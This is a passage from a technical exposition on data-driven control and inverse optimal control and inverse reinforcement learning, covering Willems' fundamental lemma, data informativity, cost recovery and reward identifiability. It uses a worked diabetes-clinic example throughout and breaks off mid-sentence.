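A matrix of overlapping windows like this is a *Hankel matrix*, and its depth is the length of the windows. We can predict what happens to a patient with a deviation of 2 who gets corrections of −1 and then 0 by taking twice the last column minus the third. The result has these corrections and deviations of 2 and 1.4. This is correct, because 1.2 × 2 − 1 = 1.4, but we didn't need to calculate a or b to predict it.

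Jan Willems and colleagues proved in 2005 that this works whenever the input is rich enough. An input sequence is *persistently exciting of order k* if its own Hankel matrix of depth k has full row rank, meaning that no fixed linear relation holds among k consecutive inputs throughout the record. *Willems' fundamental lemma* applies to reachable (or *controllable*) systems. If the input is persistently exciting of order n + L, the possible trajectories of length L are exactly the linear combinations of the recorded windows of that length. According to *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma* (Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel, 2025), such an input needs at least (n + L)(m + 1) − 1 time steps. For n = 1, L = 2 and m = 1, this minimum is five, the number of visits above.

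Some predictive controllers use the Hankel matrix in place of a model. At each step, they consider the combinations of columns that match the recent past and choose the one whose predicted future best meets the control objective. Yu, Talebi and colleagues (2021), in *On Controllability and Persistency of Excitation in Data-Driven Control*, proved that this can be equivalent to using the true model even if the system is uncontrollable, provided that the columns come from the start of the same run.

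But data this rich would also be enough to identify the system. Let the columns of X₋ be the recorded states, those of U₋ the inputs, and those of X₊ the states that followed, so that X₊ = AX₋ + BU₋. This equation has a unique solution for A and B exactly when X₋ stacked on U₋ has rank n + m. The lemma guarantees this rank for an input of order n + 1. Skipping the model therefore saves the calculation of A and B but doesn't reduce the data required.

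### One controller for every consistent system

In *Data informativity*, van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2019) asked whether data too poor to identify a system could still be enough to control it. They consider the set of all systems that could have produced the records, which is similar to the feasible reward set. The data are *informative* for a control task if a single controller accomplishes the task for every system in this set.

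The same controller must work for every system consistent with the records. Suppose the only record is x = 0, u = 1 and x⁺ = 1, which shows that b = 1 but leaves a unknown. If a were known, the rule u = −ax would remove the deviation in one step. But a rule u = kx gives x⁺ = (a + k)x, and no single k makes the deviation shrink both when a = 1 and when a = −1.

### Records made by a fixed rule

Now suppose the clinician always applies u = −0.7x, so the next deviation is (a − 0.7b)x. A patient who starts at 8 goes to 4, 2 and 1, with corrections of −5.6, −2.8 and −1.4. These records show only that a − 0.7b = 0.5. The pairs (a, b) = (1.2, 1) and (0.85, 0.5) both fit, so we can't tell from the records whether an untreated patient would get worse or recover.

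Let the cost be the sum of x² + u² over all future visits. The lowest achievable cost from x is px², where p is the positive solution of

p = 1 + a²p/(1 + b²p),

and the optimal rule is u = −abp/(1 + b²p) × x.

| | a = 1.2, b = 1 | a = 0.85, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Next deviation without treatment | 1.2x | 0.85x |
| Next deviation under the recorded rule | 0.5x | 0.5x |
| Optimal rule | u = −0.794x | u = −0.556x |
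| Cost of the optimal rule | 1.952x² | 1.946x² |
| Cost of the recorded rule | 1.987x² | 1.987x² |
| Cost of the other system's optimal rule | 2.236x² | 2.051x² |

The recorded rule stabilizes both systems at the same cost, (1 + 0.49)/(1 − 0.25) = 1.987 times x². The records therefore determine the rule's value function exactly without identifying the system. They don't show how to improve the rule, because that requires stronger correction in the first system and weaker correction in the second. A wrong guess about which system it is gives a higher cost than keeping the rule.

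Changing the rule could even make the system unstable. Under u = −(0.7 + d)x, the next deviation is (0.5 − bd)x, and for any nonzero d, some system consistent with the records becomes unstable. If b = 2/d, for instance, the deviation changes sign and grows by half at every visit. Without further knowledge, the recorded rule is the only linear rule guaranteed to work. If the clinic knows that b lies between 0.5 and 1, any gain between 0.2 and 2.2 is safe, although the records still don't show which is best.

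In higher dimensions, records made under a rule u = Kx determine at most A + BK, so for any B, some A fits them. We could distinguish the clinic's two systems with records from a colleague who uses u = −0.6x, because a deviation x then shrinks to 0.6x in the first system and 0.55x in the second.

### Which tasks need identification?

Van Waarde and colleagues give an exact test for whether the records are enough to find a stabilizing controller. They are enough if and only if X₋ has rank n and there is a matrix W with X₋W = I for which X₊W is stable, meaning that repeatedly applying X₊W shrinks every state toward zero. The controller is then u = Kx with K = U₋W.

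Each column of W is a set of weights for combining the recorded time steps, chosen so that the combined state has one unit of a single state variable and zero of the others. Applying the same weights to the recorded inputs gives the action to take in that state. Because the system is linear, applying them to the recorded next states gives the state that will follow, whatever A and B are. Finding a suitable W is a convex problem that standard software can solve.

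In the clinic, every mix gives the rule u = −0.7x and the next state 0.5x, so the records are enough to stabilize the system. If the clinician had used u = −0.1x in the first system, every mix would give the next state 1.1x. Those records would not be enough, because the state grows under the only rule they contain.

The controller need not be one that anybody deliberately used. Van Waarde and colleagues give an example of an unstable system with two state variables and one input. The record has only two transitions, one fewer than identification requires:

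| State | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −1 | (0.5, 1) |
| (0.5, 1) | −1 | (−0.25, 1) |

Only K = (−1, −0.5) stabilizes every system consistent with the record, even though the record leaves two numbers in A and B completely free.

Minimizing a quadratic cost, the sum of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, requires more informative records. The records are sufficient only if they identify A and B, except in a degenerate case where A is known and stable and QA = 0. In that case, without any input, the state adds nothing to the cost after the first step, so zero input is optimal.

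In the clinic example, the records are enough to find a stabilizing rule but not an optimal one. A rule that is optimal for every consistent system must stabilize all of them, and only u = −0.7x does. But with the cost above, that rule is optimal for just one of them, with a ≈ 0.993 and b ≈ 0.705. Whether a rule is optimal depends on what a slightly stronger or weaker correction would do, which depends on b. A clinic that only wants to keep the cost below 2x² doesn't need to know b, because the recorded rule already achieves that.

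These are the main conditions in the paper for exact records:

| Task | Condition on the records | Identification needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Find A and B | X₋ stacked on U₋ has rank n + m | Yes |
| Verify that the system is controllable | X₊ − λX₋ has rank n for every complex number λ | No |
| Stabilize using the measured state | X₋W = I and X₊W is stable for some W | No |
| Bring every state to zero in finitely many steps | X₋W = I and some power of X₊W is zero for some W | No |
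| Minimize a quadratic cost | Rank n + m, and an optimal controller exists | Yes, apart from the degenerate case |
| Stabilize using measured outputs | Rank n + m, and a stabilizing controller exists | Yes, if no recorded input is redundant |

The clinician's rule uses only a measurement, but the controllers considered for the task in the last row respond to each measurement one step late. They therefore have to allow for the effect of the current input, which the fixed-rule records don't show.

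Prior knowledge can relax the conditions. Shakouri, van Waarde and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Stabilization Using Prior Knowledge on Stabilizability and Controllability*, give an example with two state variables, the second of which is zero throughout the record. The data show that the input doesn't affect the second variable, but not whether it would grow or die out if disturbed, so the records alone cannot support a stabilizing controller. If the engineer also knows that some controller can stabilize the system, then the second variable must die out by itself, and the engineer only needs to control the first.

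Knowing that the system is controllable, which is a stronger property, doesn't relax the condition. If the true system is controllable, almost all the other systems consistent with the data are too, so ruling out the exceptions leaves essentially the same uncertainty about the system.

### What noise changes

When records are noisy, many systems usually fit them, even if the records have full rank. In *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control*, van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2023) assume a known bound on the noise and look for one controller that works for every system consistent with the data and that bound. Exact optimality is then generally impossible, so they aim to guarantee stability or a level of performance. *Data-driven stabilization of continuous-time systems with noisy input-output data* (2026) applies a similar approach in continuous time.

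Suppose noise can change the next deviation by up to 0.1 in either direction. A patient with x = 1 receives the usual correction of −0.7 and has x = 0.5 at the next visit. So a − 0.7b lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the recorded rule is still certain to work. If the noise could reach 0.6, the upper limit would be 1.1 and this record could no longer guarantee stability.

A second patient with x = 1 receives a different correction. The table shows what the two records together imply about b if the true system is (1.2, 1) and the noise is zero both times.

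| Second correction | Next deviation | b without noise | b with noise up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | Between −1 and 3 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1 | Between 0.71 and 1.29 |

Both pairs of records have full rank, but after the small change, the clinic can't even be sure that the correction works in the intended direction. With noise, rank still determines whether the set of consistent systems is bounded, but the size of that set depends on how far the actions varied.

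When a fixed rule sets the correction, random changes in patients' glucose don't help separate a from b, because the correction changes along with the deviation. Averaging over more patients gives a better estimate of a − 0.7b but doesn't determine b separately.

Noise also affects predictions made directly from the Hankel matrix. Suppose the first patient in this section had drifted from 0 to 0.01 between the first two visits without any correction. The first column would then contain three zeros and 0.01, and adding multiples of it could produce any prediction for the second deviation. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists, among the requirements of this kind of predictive control, suitable regularization, which is a penalty that limits such combinations. The bounds on the method's prediction errors depend on the size of the noise.

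### When must the inputs be exciting?

An engineer planning an experiment has no records to test yet, but can choose an input that is guaranteed to reveal all trajectories of length L. The fundamental lemma gives this guarantee, for every controllable system and every starting state, if the input is persistently exciting of order n + L. Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel proved in their 2025 paper on the lemma that this condition is also necessary for a guarantee this broad.

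The same three researchers considered stabilization in *Experiment design using prior knowledge on controllability and stabilizability* (2025). To guarantee data sufficient for stabilization, an input planned in advance must be persistently exciting of order n + 1, the same order that identification requires. If the input falls short, the recorded states don't span all n dimensions for at least one controllable system and starting state, but a particular record may still pass the weaker rank test.

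If the system may be uncontrollable, no input can guarantee that the data will identify it, because part of the state may never move. An input of order n + 1 still guarantees data good enough to stabilize the system, as long as some controller can stabilize it.

Guarantees that allow rare exceptions require less excitation. Yang and Lee (2026), in *A note on input signal generators*, study systems with one input and one output whose internal state is not recorded. For three state variables, applying the fundamental lemma directly takes three sinusoids and a constant, but two sinusoids are enough for almost all systems and starting states. Knowing the system's structure can also reduce the excitation needed. For ten identical vehicles with four state variables each, a result by Yu and colleagues lowers the required order from 40 + L to 4 + L. However, *Data-Driven Control in Infinite-Dimensional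 Spaces* (2026) shows that classical excitation no longer guarantees informative data in infinite-dimensional systems, and introduces a stronger condition.

Existing records are enough if they pass the test for the task. *Beyond the fundamental lemma* (Camlibel and Rapisarda, 2024) gives a necessary and sufficient rank condition for identifying the system from inputs and outputs alone, up to a change of state coordinates. The test requires bounds on the size of the system, and the data determine how deep a Hankel matrix to use.

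The experiment can be much shorter if the engineer can choose each input after seeing the previous results. For a controllable system with seven state variables and three inputs, an input planned in advance takes at least 31 steps to guarantee identification, while Shakouri and colleagues' adaptive method takes 10. In this method, whenever the current state is a combination of earlier ones, the engineer finds a linear relation that all the recorded states and inputs satisfy, then chooses an input that breaks it. In the clinic's records, that relation is u + 0.7x = 0. Without noise, one visit with any other correction would identify both a and b, provided the patient isn't exactly on target.

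The clinician could do this without abandoning the rule. *Derivative free data-driven stabilization of continuous-time linear systems from input-output data* (2026) shows that, for continuous-time systems with one input and under some technical conditions, a feedback rule with a sufficiently exciting signal added to it still produces informative data.

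## When do an expert's actions reveal the cost being minimized?

Suppose the clinician corrects each patient's glucose in the way that minimizes some long-run cost, and an analyst wants to know that cost. The analyst knows how glucose responds to corrections and has a record of deviations and corrections, but not of costs. Engineers call this problem *inverse optimal control*. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, trace it to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in a 1964 paper when a linear control system is optimal at all. The best-understood case has linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, the sum over time of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where Q penalizes deviations x and R penalizes corrections u.

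### What one feedback rule reveals

In the one-dimensional clinic, x⁺ = 1.2x + u, and the cost is the sum of qx² + ru². As with rewards, doubling both q and r leaves the best rule unchanged, so the clinician's actions can reveal at most the ratio q/r. Analysts fix the scale by convention, for example by setting r = 1.

If the clinician always applies u = −gx, the next deviation is cx with c = a − bg. Solving the earlier equations for the optimal rule backward gives

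q/r = (g/b)(1/c − a).

For the recorded rule u = −0.7x, this ratio is 0.7 × (1/0.5 − 1.2) = 0.56. The clinician acts as if a squared unit of deviation had 0.56 times the weight of a squared unit of correction. A gain of 0.794 gives a ratio of 1, which matches the cost used earlier.

Some rules are not optimal for any such cost. The rule u = −0.3x shrinks the deviation to 0.9x at each visit, but the formula gives a ratio of about −0.03, and a negative q would reward deviations. Records of this rule therefore refute the assumption that the clinician is optimal. Such a refutation is usually impossible, because every gain between 0.37 and 1.2 is optimal for exactly one ratio. For example, a clinician who weighs both terms equally but habitually undercorrects, with a gain of 0.7 instead of 0.794, leaves the same records as an optimal clinician with a ratio of 0.56.

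### More unknowns than the rule has entries

With n state variables and m inputs, the feedback gain has mn entries, while a symmetric Q has n(n + 1)/2. For two state variables and one input, the gain has two entries and Q has three, so a family of costs must fit the same gain even after we fix R = 1.

As an example, suppose insulin changes the rate at which glucose moves. The state is the deviation x₁ and its rate of change x₂, with dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = u. A clinician who applies u = −x₁ − 2x₂ minimizes the integral of

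x₁² + 2cx₁x₂ + 2x₂² + u²

for every c between about −1.4 and 1.4. The reason is that 2x₁x₂ is the time derivative of x₁². Its integral from the first visit until the deviation dies out is −x₁(0)², whatever the clinician does in between, so the cross term shifts the total cost by a fixed amount. The number c expresses how much the clinician minds glucose that is high and still rising, and no record of this rule can reveal it. If the analyst knows that Q is diagonal, then c = 0 and the gains g₁ = 1 and g₂ = 2 determine the rest: the weight on x₁² is g₁² = 1, and the weight on x₂² is g₂² − 2g₁ = 2.

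Yu, Ni and Jiang (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics*, give the general construction for systems with fewer independent inputs than states. Such a system has a nonzero symmetric matrix S with SB = 0. Adding τ(AᵀS + SA) to Q and subtracting τS from the penalty on the final state changes the total cost by a constant, for any number τ. (Reward functions in Markov decision processes have a similar freedom.)

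This freedom doesn't affect which corrections are optimal as long as the clinician keeps treating patients until the deviation dies out. If treatment stops at a fixed time T, the cross term adds cx₁(T)² to the cost, so the optimal corrections depend on c.

### The recovery matrix

An analyst may have only part of a trajectory, and the cost may not be quadratic. Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, handle both complications when the dynamics are known. They assume that the cost at each step is ωᵀφ(x, u), a weighted sum of d known features with unknown weights ω. Let uₖ be the input that leads to state xₖ, so that xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ). Let the *costate* λₖ be the rate at which the remaining cost rises with xₖ. An optimal trajectory then satisfies

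λₖ = (∂φ/∂xₖ)ᵀω + (∂f/∂xₖ)ᵀλₖ₊₁

0 = (∂φ/∂uₖ)ᵀω + (∂f/∂uₖ)ᵀλₖ.

The first equation adds the immediate cost of a small change in the state to the change's effect on the next state. The second requires that no small change in the input lowers the total cost.

The records supply all the derivatives, so the unknowns are the weights and the costates. Suppose the records cover l consecutive steps, and let λ be the costate just after them. Working backward from λ, the first equation expresses every earlier costate as a linear function of ω and λ. Substituting these into the second equation gives m linear equations for each recorded step:

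H (ω, λ) = 0.

The *recovery matrix* H has ml rows and d + n columns. The vector λ accounts for everything that happens after the records stop, so an incomplete record can be enough to identify the cost.

If the features include the right ones, the true weights solve these equations, so the rank of H can't exceed d + n − 1. When the rank reaches that number, all solutions are multiples of one another, so the weights are unique up to scale. Reaching that rank takes at least (d + n − 1)/m steps, rounded up.

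The clinic has two features, x² and u², and one state variable, so two visits are enough. In the recorded treatment, corrections of −5.6 and −2.8 brought a patient to deviations of 4 and then 2. The equations are

12.8q − 11.2r + 1.44λ = 0

4q − 5.6r + 1.2λ = 0,

and their solutions are the multiples of (0.56, 1, 2.8). Two visits give the same ratio as the complete rule. If the patient had been on target with no corrections, the coefficients of q and r would all have been zero, and the record would have revealed nothing about either.

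The rank also helps to check the features, which the rank of stored data in adaptive control could not do. If the features cannot explain the trajectory, enough data will tend to raise the rank to d + n, and then only zero weights solve the equations. If several combinations of features explain it, the rank stays below d + n − 1 however long the record is. This happens at the clinic if the product xu is added as a third feature, because the rule u = −gx gives only one number, g, and there are now two ratios between weights to find. So listing more candidate features reduces the risk of omitting the right one but makes a unique answer less likely.

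Noise tends to give H full rank, so Jin and colleagues look at its singular values instead of its rank. They add records until the second-smallest singular value is at least, say, 100 times the smallest, then choose the weights that come closest to solving the equations.

In a simulation with two states, one input and 100 steps, they compared this method with earlier ones that use the same optimality conditions but ignore what happens after the records end. The earlier methods needed 25 steps to find the weights when the record began at step 1, and 60 when it began at step 3. For later starts, those methods settled on (0.018, −0.382, 0.924) instead of the true (0.507, 0.845, 0.169) until the record reached the end of the trajectory. The recovery matrix gave the right weights after about 20 steps wherever the record began, although the theoretical minimum is four.

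Jin and colleagues also simulated a two-link robot arm that moved between two poses in 2,000 steps while minimizing 0.6τ₁² + 0.4τ₂², where τ₁ and τ₂ are the joint torques. They added noise to the recorded motion and tried almost every starting point.

| Candidate features | Standard deviation of noise | Average steps needed | Average relative error in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two correct ones | 0.00001 | 65 | 0.0018 |
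| The two correct ones | 0.0001 | 101 | 0.0017 |
| The two correct ones | 0.001 | 289 | 0.0010 |
| The correct ones and four irrelevant ones | 0.0001 | 414 | 0.0032 |

Without noise, three steps could be enough for the two correct features, and five for all six features. Noise made the algorithm wait for more data, which kept the error low. But the simulated arm followed an optimal path and the candidates always included the correct features, and neither condition is guaranteed for a person's arm.

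### Controllers that replan at every step

Many controllers use *receding-horizon control*, planning several steps ahead, carrying out only the first action, and then planning again from the new state. A record of such a controller contains only the first step of each plan, so the optimality conditions for a single trajectory don't apply. Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, work out what these records reveal about the cost when the dynamics and the planning horizon are known. Their cost is quadratic but may also include linear terms, such as a fixed penalty per unit of insulin.

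The first action is always u = Mx + v, where the matrix M and the vector v depend on the cost. Let p be the number of unknown cost parameters after fixing the scale, and let K be the number of recorded pairs of state and action. The parameters can be unique only if

p ≤ Km and p ≤ m(n + 1).

The first bound holds because the records contain Km action values. The second holds because M and v together have m(n + 1) entries, and more records of the same rule don't add any. Without linear terms, v is zero and the second bound becomes p ≤ mn. For two states and one input, that bound is 2, but Q has three entries. A known price for insulin could help, because it would shift the rule by a constant without adding an unknown.

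Meeting both bounds doesn't guarantee a unique answer. The answer is unique if and only if just one set of parameters reproduces every recorded action. Checking this means solving a system of polynomial equations, because the later actions in each plan are also unknown and the optimality equations multiply them by the cost parameters. Software can list the solutions when there are finitely many.

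A new record doesn't help identify the cost if its state is in the *affine hull* of the states already recorded, the set of all weighted sums of those states with weights that add up to one. Weights can be negative, so the hull of two distinct states is the whole line through them. Suppose two costs reproduce all the recorded actions. Their rules agree at the recorded states and, because both have the form Mx + v, throughout the hull. Both costs therefore correctly predict what the expert would do there, even if neither is the expert's true cost, so another record from the hull can't rule out either one.

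If there are no linear terms, the weights don't have to add up to one. In the example with two glucose states, the action is −1 at (1, 0) and −2 at (0, 1), so it is −5 at (3, 1) for every possible c. After those two records, further patients treated by the same rule add no information about the cost.

Outside the hull, the prediction error is at most the distance from the hull times the size of the difference between the two matrices M. If the expert's Q and R are known and only the linear terms are missing, M is known too, and a single record determines v, so predictions are exact at every state. The linear terms are still not uniquely determined, because they have n + m unknown coefficients and v has only m entries.

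If every consistent cost gives exact predictions, an analyst can fit the rule directly without estimating a cost. The reason to estimate a cost is to predict behavior when something else changes, such as the planning horizon. Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil tested such predictions on a discrete-time version of the system in the two-state glucose example, with a simulated expert that planned 10 steps ahead. They recorded eight steps of one run, treated R as known, and estimated Q. They then predicted the expert's first action at 1,000 new states for planning horizons of 4 and 2. In the noisy records, the actions had random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percent of the typical action. The table gives the mean prediction errors.

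| Method | Horizon 4 | Horizon 2 | Horizon 4, noisy records | Horizon 2, noisy records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the rule directly | 0.70 | 1.86 | 0.68 | 1.84 |
| Estimate Q as if the expert had made one eight-step plan | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Estimate Q and allow for replanning | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

Estimating a cost clearly beat fitting the rule. But the test had three unknowns and a bound of two, so even exact records couldn't determine Q. The estimate from those records differed from the true matrix by 0.24 (the root of the summed squared differences). All the costs that fit the records agree for a horizon of 10 but may disagree for other horizons. The size of the errors therefore depends partly on which of these costs the optimizer returned, and one run of one system can't show how much worse the errors would have been with another cost.

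### Estimating the cost from stored observations

The concurrent learning methods described earlier used the Bellman error to find an unknown value function for a known cost. Self, Harlan and Kamalapurkar (2018) apply the same error to an expert whose cost is also unknown in *Online inverse reinforcement learning for nonlinear systems*. The observer writes both the running cost and the value function as weighted sums of known functions. If the expert is optimal, the Bellman error is zero at every recorded state and action. This condition is linear in all the weights, as is the requirement that each recorded action be optimal for the value function.

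Setting every weight to zero satisfies these equations, so the observer must fix one control weight, which also sets the scale of the others. With L weights for the state cost, P for the value function and m for the inputs, the matrix of stored regressors must have rank L + P + m − 1. Least squares then gives the remaining weights.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, dx/dt = 0.75x + u, the expert applies u = −2x. Let the running cost be qx² + u² and the value function wx². A record with x = 1 and u = −2 gives w = 2, because the optimal action is −wx. The Bellman error is then

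2w(0.75 − 2) + q + 4 = q − 1,

so q = 1. An observer who believes that the coefficient is 0.5 instead of 0.75 gets 2w(0.5 − 2) + q + 4 = q − 2 and concludes that q = 2. An error of a third in the dynamics doubles the estimated cost, and the equations still hold exactly.

Self and colleagues therefore estimate the dynamics along with the cost, using concurrent learning, and purge records stored with poor estimates of the dynamics. They simulated a nonlinear system with three unknown dynamics parameters. The observer was given the correct functional forms of the dynamics, cost and value function, and its estimates of all three converged.

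Purging old records causes a problem when the expert is good at the task. By the time the observer has learned the dynamics, the expert may have brought the system to its target, so new records contain states and actions close to zero. *Online inverse reinforcement learning with limited data* (Self, Mahmud and colleagues, 2020) shows this in a simulated tracking task with two states and one input. After the purge, the cost estimates barely changed and never reached the true values.

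To fix this, they use stored data to estimate the expert's feedback rule as well. The observer then picks random states, computes what the estimated rule would do there, and treats the results as additional records. With these records, the cost estimates converged. The additional records contain no new information about the expert, but they help because the estimated rule preserves the information from the early records, which the observer can then combine with the better model of the dynamics. The number of unknowns must also be small enough to allow a unique answer. It was in this simulation, where the unknowns were two diagonal entries of Q and the rule had two entries.

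### When the dynamics are also unknown

If the analyst knows neither the cost nor the dynamics, the records of the rule u = −0.7x become almost useless. They fit both (a, b) = (1.2, 1) and (0.85, 0.5), as the previous section showed. The cost ratio is 0.56 for the first system and 1.61 for the second. In general, the records imply a = 0.5 + 0.7b, and the formula for the ratio becomes

q/r = 1.05/b − 0.49.

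As b ranges from 0 to 2.14, this quantity takes every positive value. A clinician who cares a lot about high glucose and has a weak drug leaves the same records as one who cares little and has a strong drug.

One solution is to learn the dynamics from other records. In *3DIOC*, Qu, He and Duan (2024) combine one optimal trajectory from the expert with one separate trajectory whose inputs vary enough to capture the dynamics. The second trajectory doesn't have to show good control. Its data form the Hankel matrix of the fundamental lemma, which replaces the system's equations in the optimality conditions, so the method never calculates A or B. If Q penalizes the outputs, the method also needs only measured outputs, not the full state.

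The method has two rank conditions. First, a Hankel matrix of depth D built from the separate trajectory must have rank mD + n, where D is the length of the expert's trajectory. The matrix then represents every possible trajectory of that length. Second, a matrix built from both trajectories must have rank one less than the number of unknowns, which are the entries of Q and R and some multipliers for the first few steps. Q and R are then unique up to scale. At the clinic, a colleague's records with varied corrections would be enough to determine that a = 1.2 and b = 1, and the clinician's own records would then give the ratio of 0.56.

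The expert's records can also be enough by themselves if the expert's rule changes over time. This happens naturally when a task has a fixed end. Suppose that treatment at the clinic ends at a known visit and that the clinician minimizes the sum of x² + u², including the final deviation. Counting back from the last correction, the optimal gains are 0.6, 0.759, 0.788 and 0.793. The last correction turns x into 0.6x and the one before it turns x into 0.441x, which gives

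a − 0.6b = 0.6 and a − 0.759b = 0.441.

So b = 1 and a = 1.2. If the analyst knows that the final deviation has the same weight as the others, they can infer from the last gain that q = r. Nearly all this information comes from the end of treatment. The gains of 0.788 and 0.793 are so close that a little noise would make a and b impossible to separate.

Yu, Ni and Jiang turn this idea into an exact condition for continuous time. Let the expert's gain be K(t) and its average over the horizon K̄. Trajectories from enough different starting states determine K(t) and the closed-loop matrix A − BK(t) at every moment. These determine A and B separately if and only if

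∫ (K(t) − K̄)(K(t) − K̄)ᵀ dt

has a positive smallest eigenvalue. With one input, the gain only has to change. With several, the changes must cover every input direction.

This is a Gram matrix of changes in the expert's rule. Cao, Li and colleagues have a similar matrix, but they assume that the dynamics, Q and the final-state penalty are known. R is then unique if and only if ∫ K(t)K(t)ᵀ dt has full rank. A constant gain can meet that condition, but it cannot separate A from B.

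Once A and B are known, the cost can be recovered only if every admissible change in Q and R changes the optimal gain. Yu, Ni and Jiang measure this with another index, which must be positive. They fix the scale and assume the final-state penalty is a known multiple of Q. This assumption restricts the trade-off between that penalty and Q described earlier.

Yu, Ni and Jiang tested their method on simulated records with noise in both states and inputs. On a system with four states and two inputs, they used 16 trajectories and compared the method with a baseline that estimates A and B by ordinary regression. The median squared error in the dynamics was 0.079, against 0.390 for the baseline, and the error in the cost was 0.059, against 0.334. They attribute the advantage partly to their use of the changing gain. But the changing gain also helps the baseline, because it makes the recorded states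 and inputs span enough directions for regression, so the gap is better evidence about how the two methods handle noise than about what the records contain.

Two deliberately poor datasets from the same system show how recovery fails. The first contained eight trajectories that started near the target and covered only 0.2 seconds of a 4-second task. The smallest eigenvalue of the gain matrix was 0.005, and the cost index was nearly zero. The mean squared error was 2.00 for the dynamics and 0.677 for the cost.

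The second dataset covered a whole 2-second task, but the analyst used only the first 3 percent of it to estimate the cost. The eigenvalue was 1.873 and the error in the dynamics stayed at 0.066, yet the cost estimate was poor. The gain barely changes over such a short time, and a constant gain for this system has only eight entries, fewer than the twelve unknown entries in Q and R after fixing the scale.

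## When do an expert's actions reveal the reward in a Markov decision process?

A quadratic cost has only a few unknown weights, but a general Markov decision process has a separate reward for each action in each state. An expert's policy therefore reveals much less about the reward.

Suppose an analyst knows the dynamics and also knows an exactly optimal policy without error. Optimality only means that no other action would have done better, so the policy limits the reward through inequalities. Setting every reward to zero satisfies them all, because every policy is then optimal. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, restate the classical description of all the solutions as a formula. Its discounted version is

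r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − A(s, a).

Here V can be any function of the state, and s′ is the next state. A is zero for the expert's own actions and can be any nonnegative number for the others. It measures the loss from taking a different action once and then returning to the expert's policy.

In the diabetes clinic with two states and two actions, V has two free numbers and A has two more, so all four rewards can vary. We got a simple range for the burden k earlier, from 0 to 9, only because we assumed a reward function with a single unknown.

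### Experts who choose at random

Real experts don't make the same choice every time. If they choose better actions more often, their choice frequencies reveal how much better those actions are, which is the missing A.

The standard model is the *entropy-regularized* expert, who maximizes the expected discounted sum of r(s, a) − λ log π(a|s). The second term is a bonus for randomness, and the positive number λ sets its weight. Let V(s) be the highest achievable value, and let Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] be the value of taking action a first. The optimal policy is then

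π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ), with V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/λ).

Taking logarithms and substituting for Q gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where v is the value function V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that any other function v gives a reward that fits equally well. If we define r by this formula, then λ log π(a|s) + v(s) takes the place of Q(s, a). Since the probabilities sum to one, λ log Σₐ exp(Q/λ) equals v(s). So v satisfies the equation for the optimal value function, which has only one solution because γ is less than 1.

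With two states and two actions, there are four rewards. The policy gives one independent probability per state, which leaves two free numbers, v(high) and v(in range). In general, there is one free number per state. One of these degrees of freedom is harmless, because adding a constant c to every value of v adds the same amount, (1 − γ)c, to every reward.

Suppose λ = 1, γ = 0.9, and clinicians raise the dose at 80 percent of visits with high glucose and 20 percent of visits with glucose in range. The dynamics are the same as before: raising the dose brings high glucose into range, and nothing else changes the state. These two reward functions both produce exactly that policy:

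| | v = 0 in both states | v(high) = 16.09, v(in range) = 19.17 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the dose when high | −0.22 | −1.39 |
| Keep the dose when high | −1.61 | 0 |
| Raise the dose when in range | −1.61 | 0.31 |
| Keep the dose when in range | −0.22 | 1.69 |

In the first column, clinicians raise the dose of a patient with high glucose because they like doing so, and the future doesn't matter. In the second, raising the dose is a burden of 1.39 that clinicians accept because being in range is worth 1.69 per visit. If the clinic received a batch of inert insulin, clinicians would still raise the dose at 80 percent of visits with high glucose under the first reward function, but at only 20 percent under the second.

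The two columns differ by a term of the form v(s) − γE[v(s′)]. Adding such a term is called *potential shaping*. It adds reward for entering some states and subtracts the same amount, discounted, for leaving them. Researchers have known since 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Cao and colleagues showed that shaping is the only ambiguity in the reward for an entropy-regularized expert with known λ and known dynamics. If λ is unknown, the scale of the reward is also undetermined.

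### A second environment

Records from a period with inert insulin would settle the question. If clinicians then raised the dose for 20 percent of patients with high glucose, raising it would in itself be worse than keeping it by log 4 = 1.39. With working insulin, raising the dose is better overall by the same 1.39, so its later benefit must be worth 2 log 4 = 2.77. The value of being in range therefore exceeds the value of being high by 2.77/0.9 = 3.08, and the reward function is determined up to a constant.

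More generally, suppose two experts have the same reward function and the same λ but face different dynamics or discount factors. Applying the formula to each expert must give the same reward, so

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)].

This is one linear equation for each state and action, and the unknowns are the two value functions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a rank condition. Let T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities under action a. For each action, write I − γ₁T₁ₐ next to I − γ₂T₂ₐ, and stack the results. With |S| states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. (Full rank is impossible because of the constant.)

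The clinic has two states, so the required rank is 3. Working and inert insulin pass this test. But two environments can differ a great deal and still fail. Suppose one clinic has a drug that brings high glucose into range only one time in ten, but permanently. Another has a drug that always works, but only until the following visit, when glucose is high again whatever the clinician does. With γ = 0.9 at both, the rows of the two matrices are:

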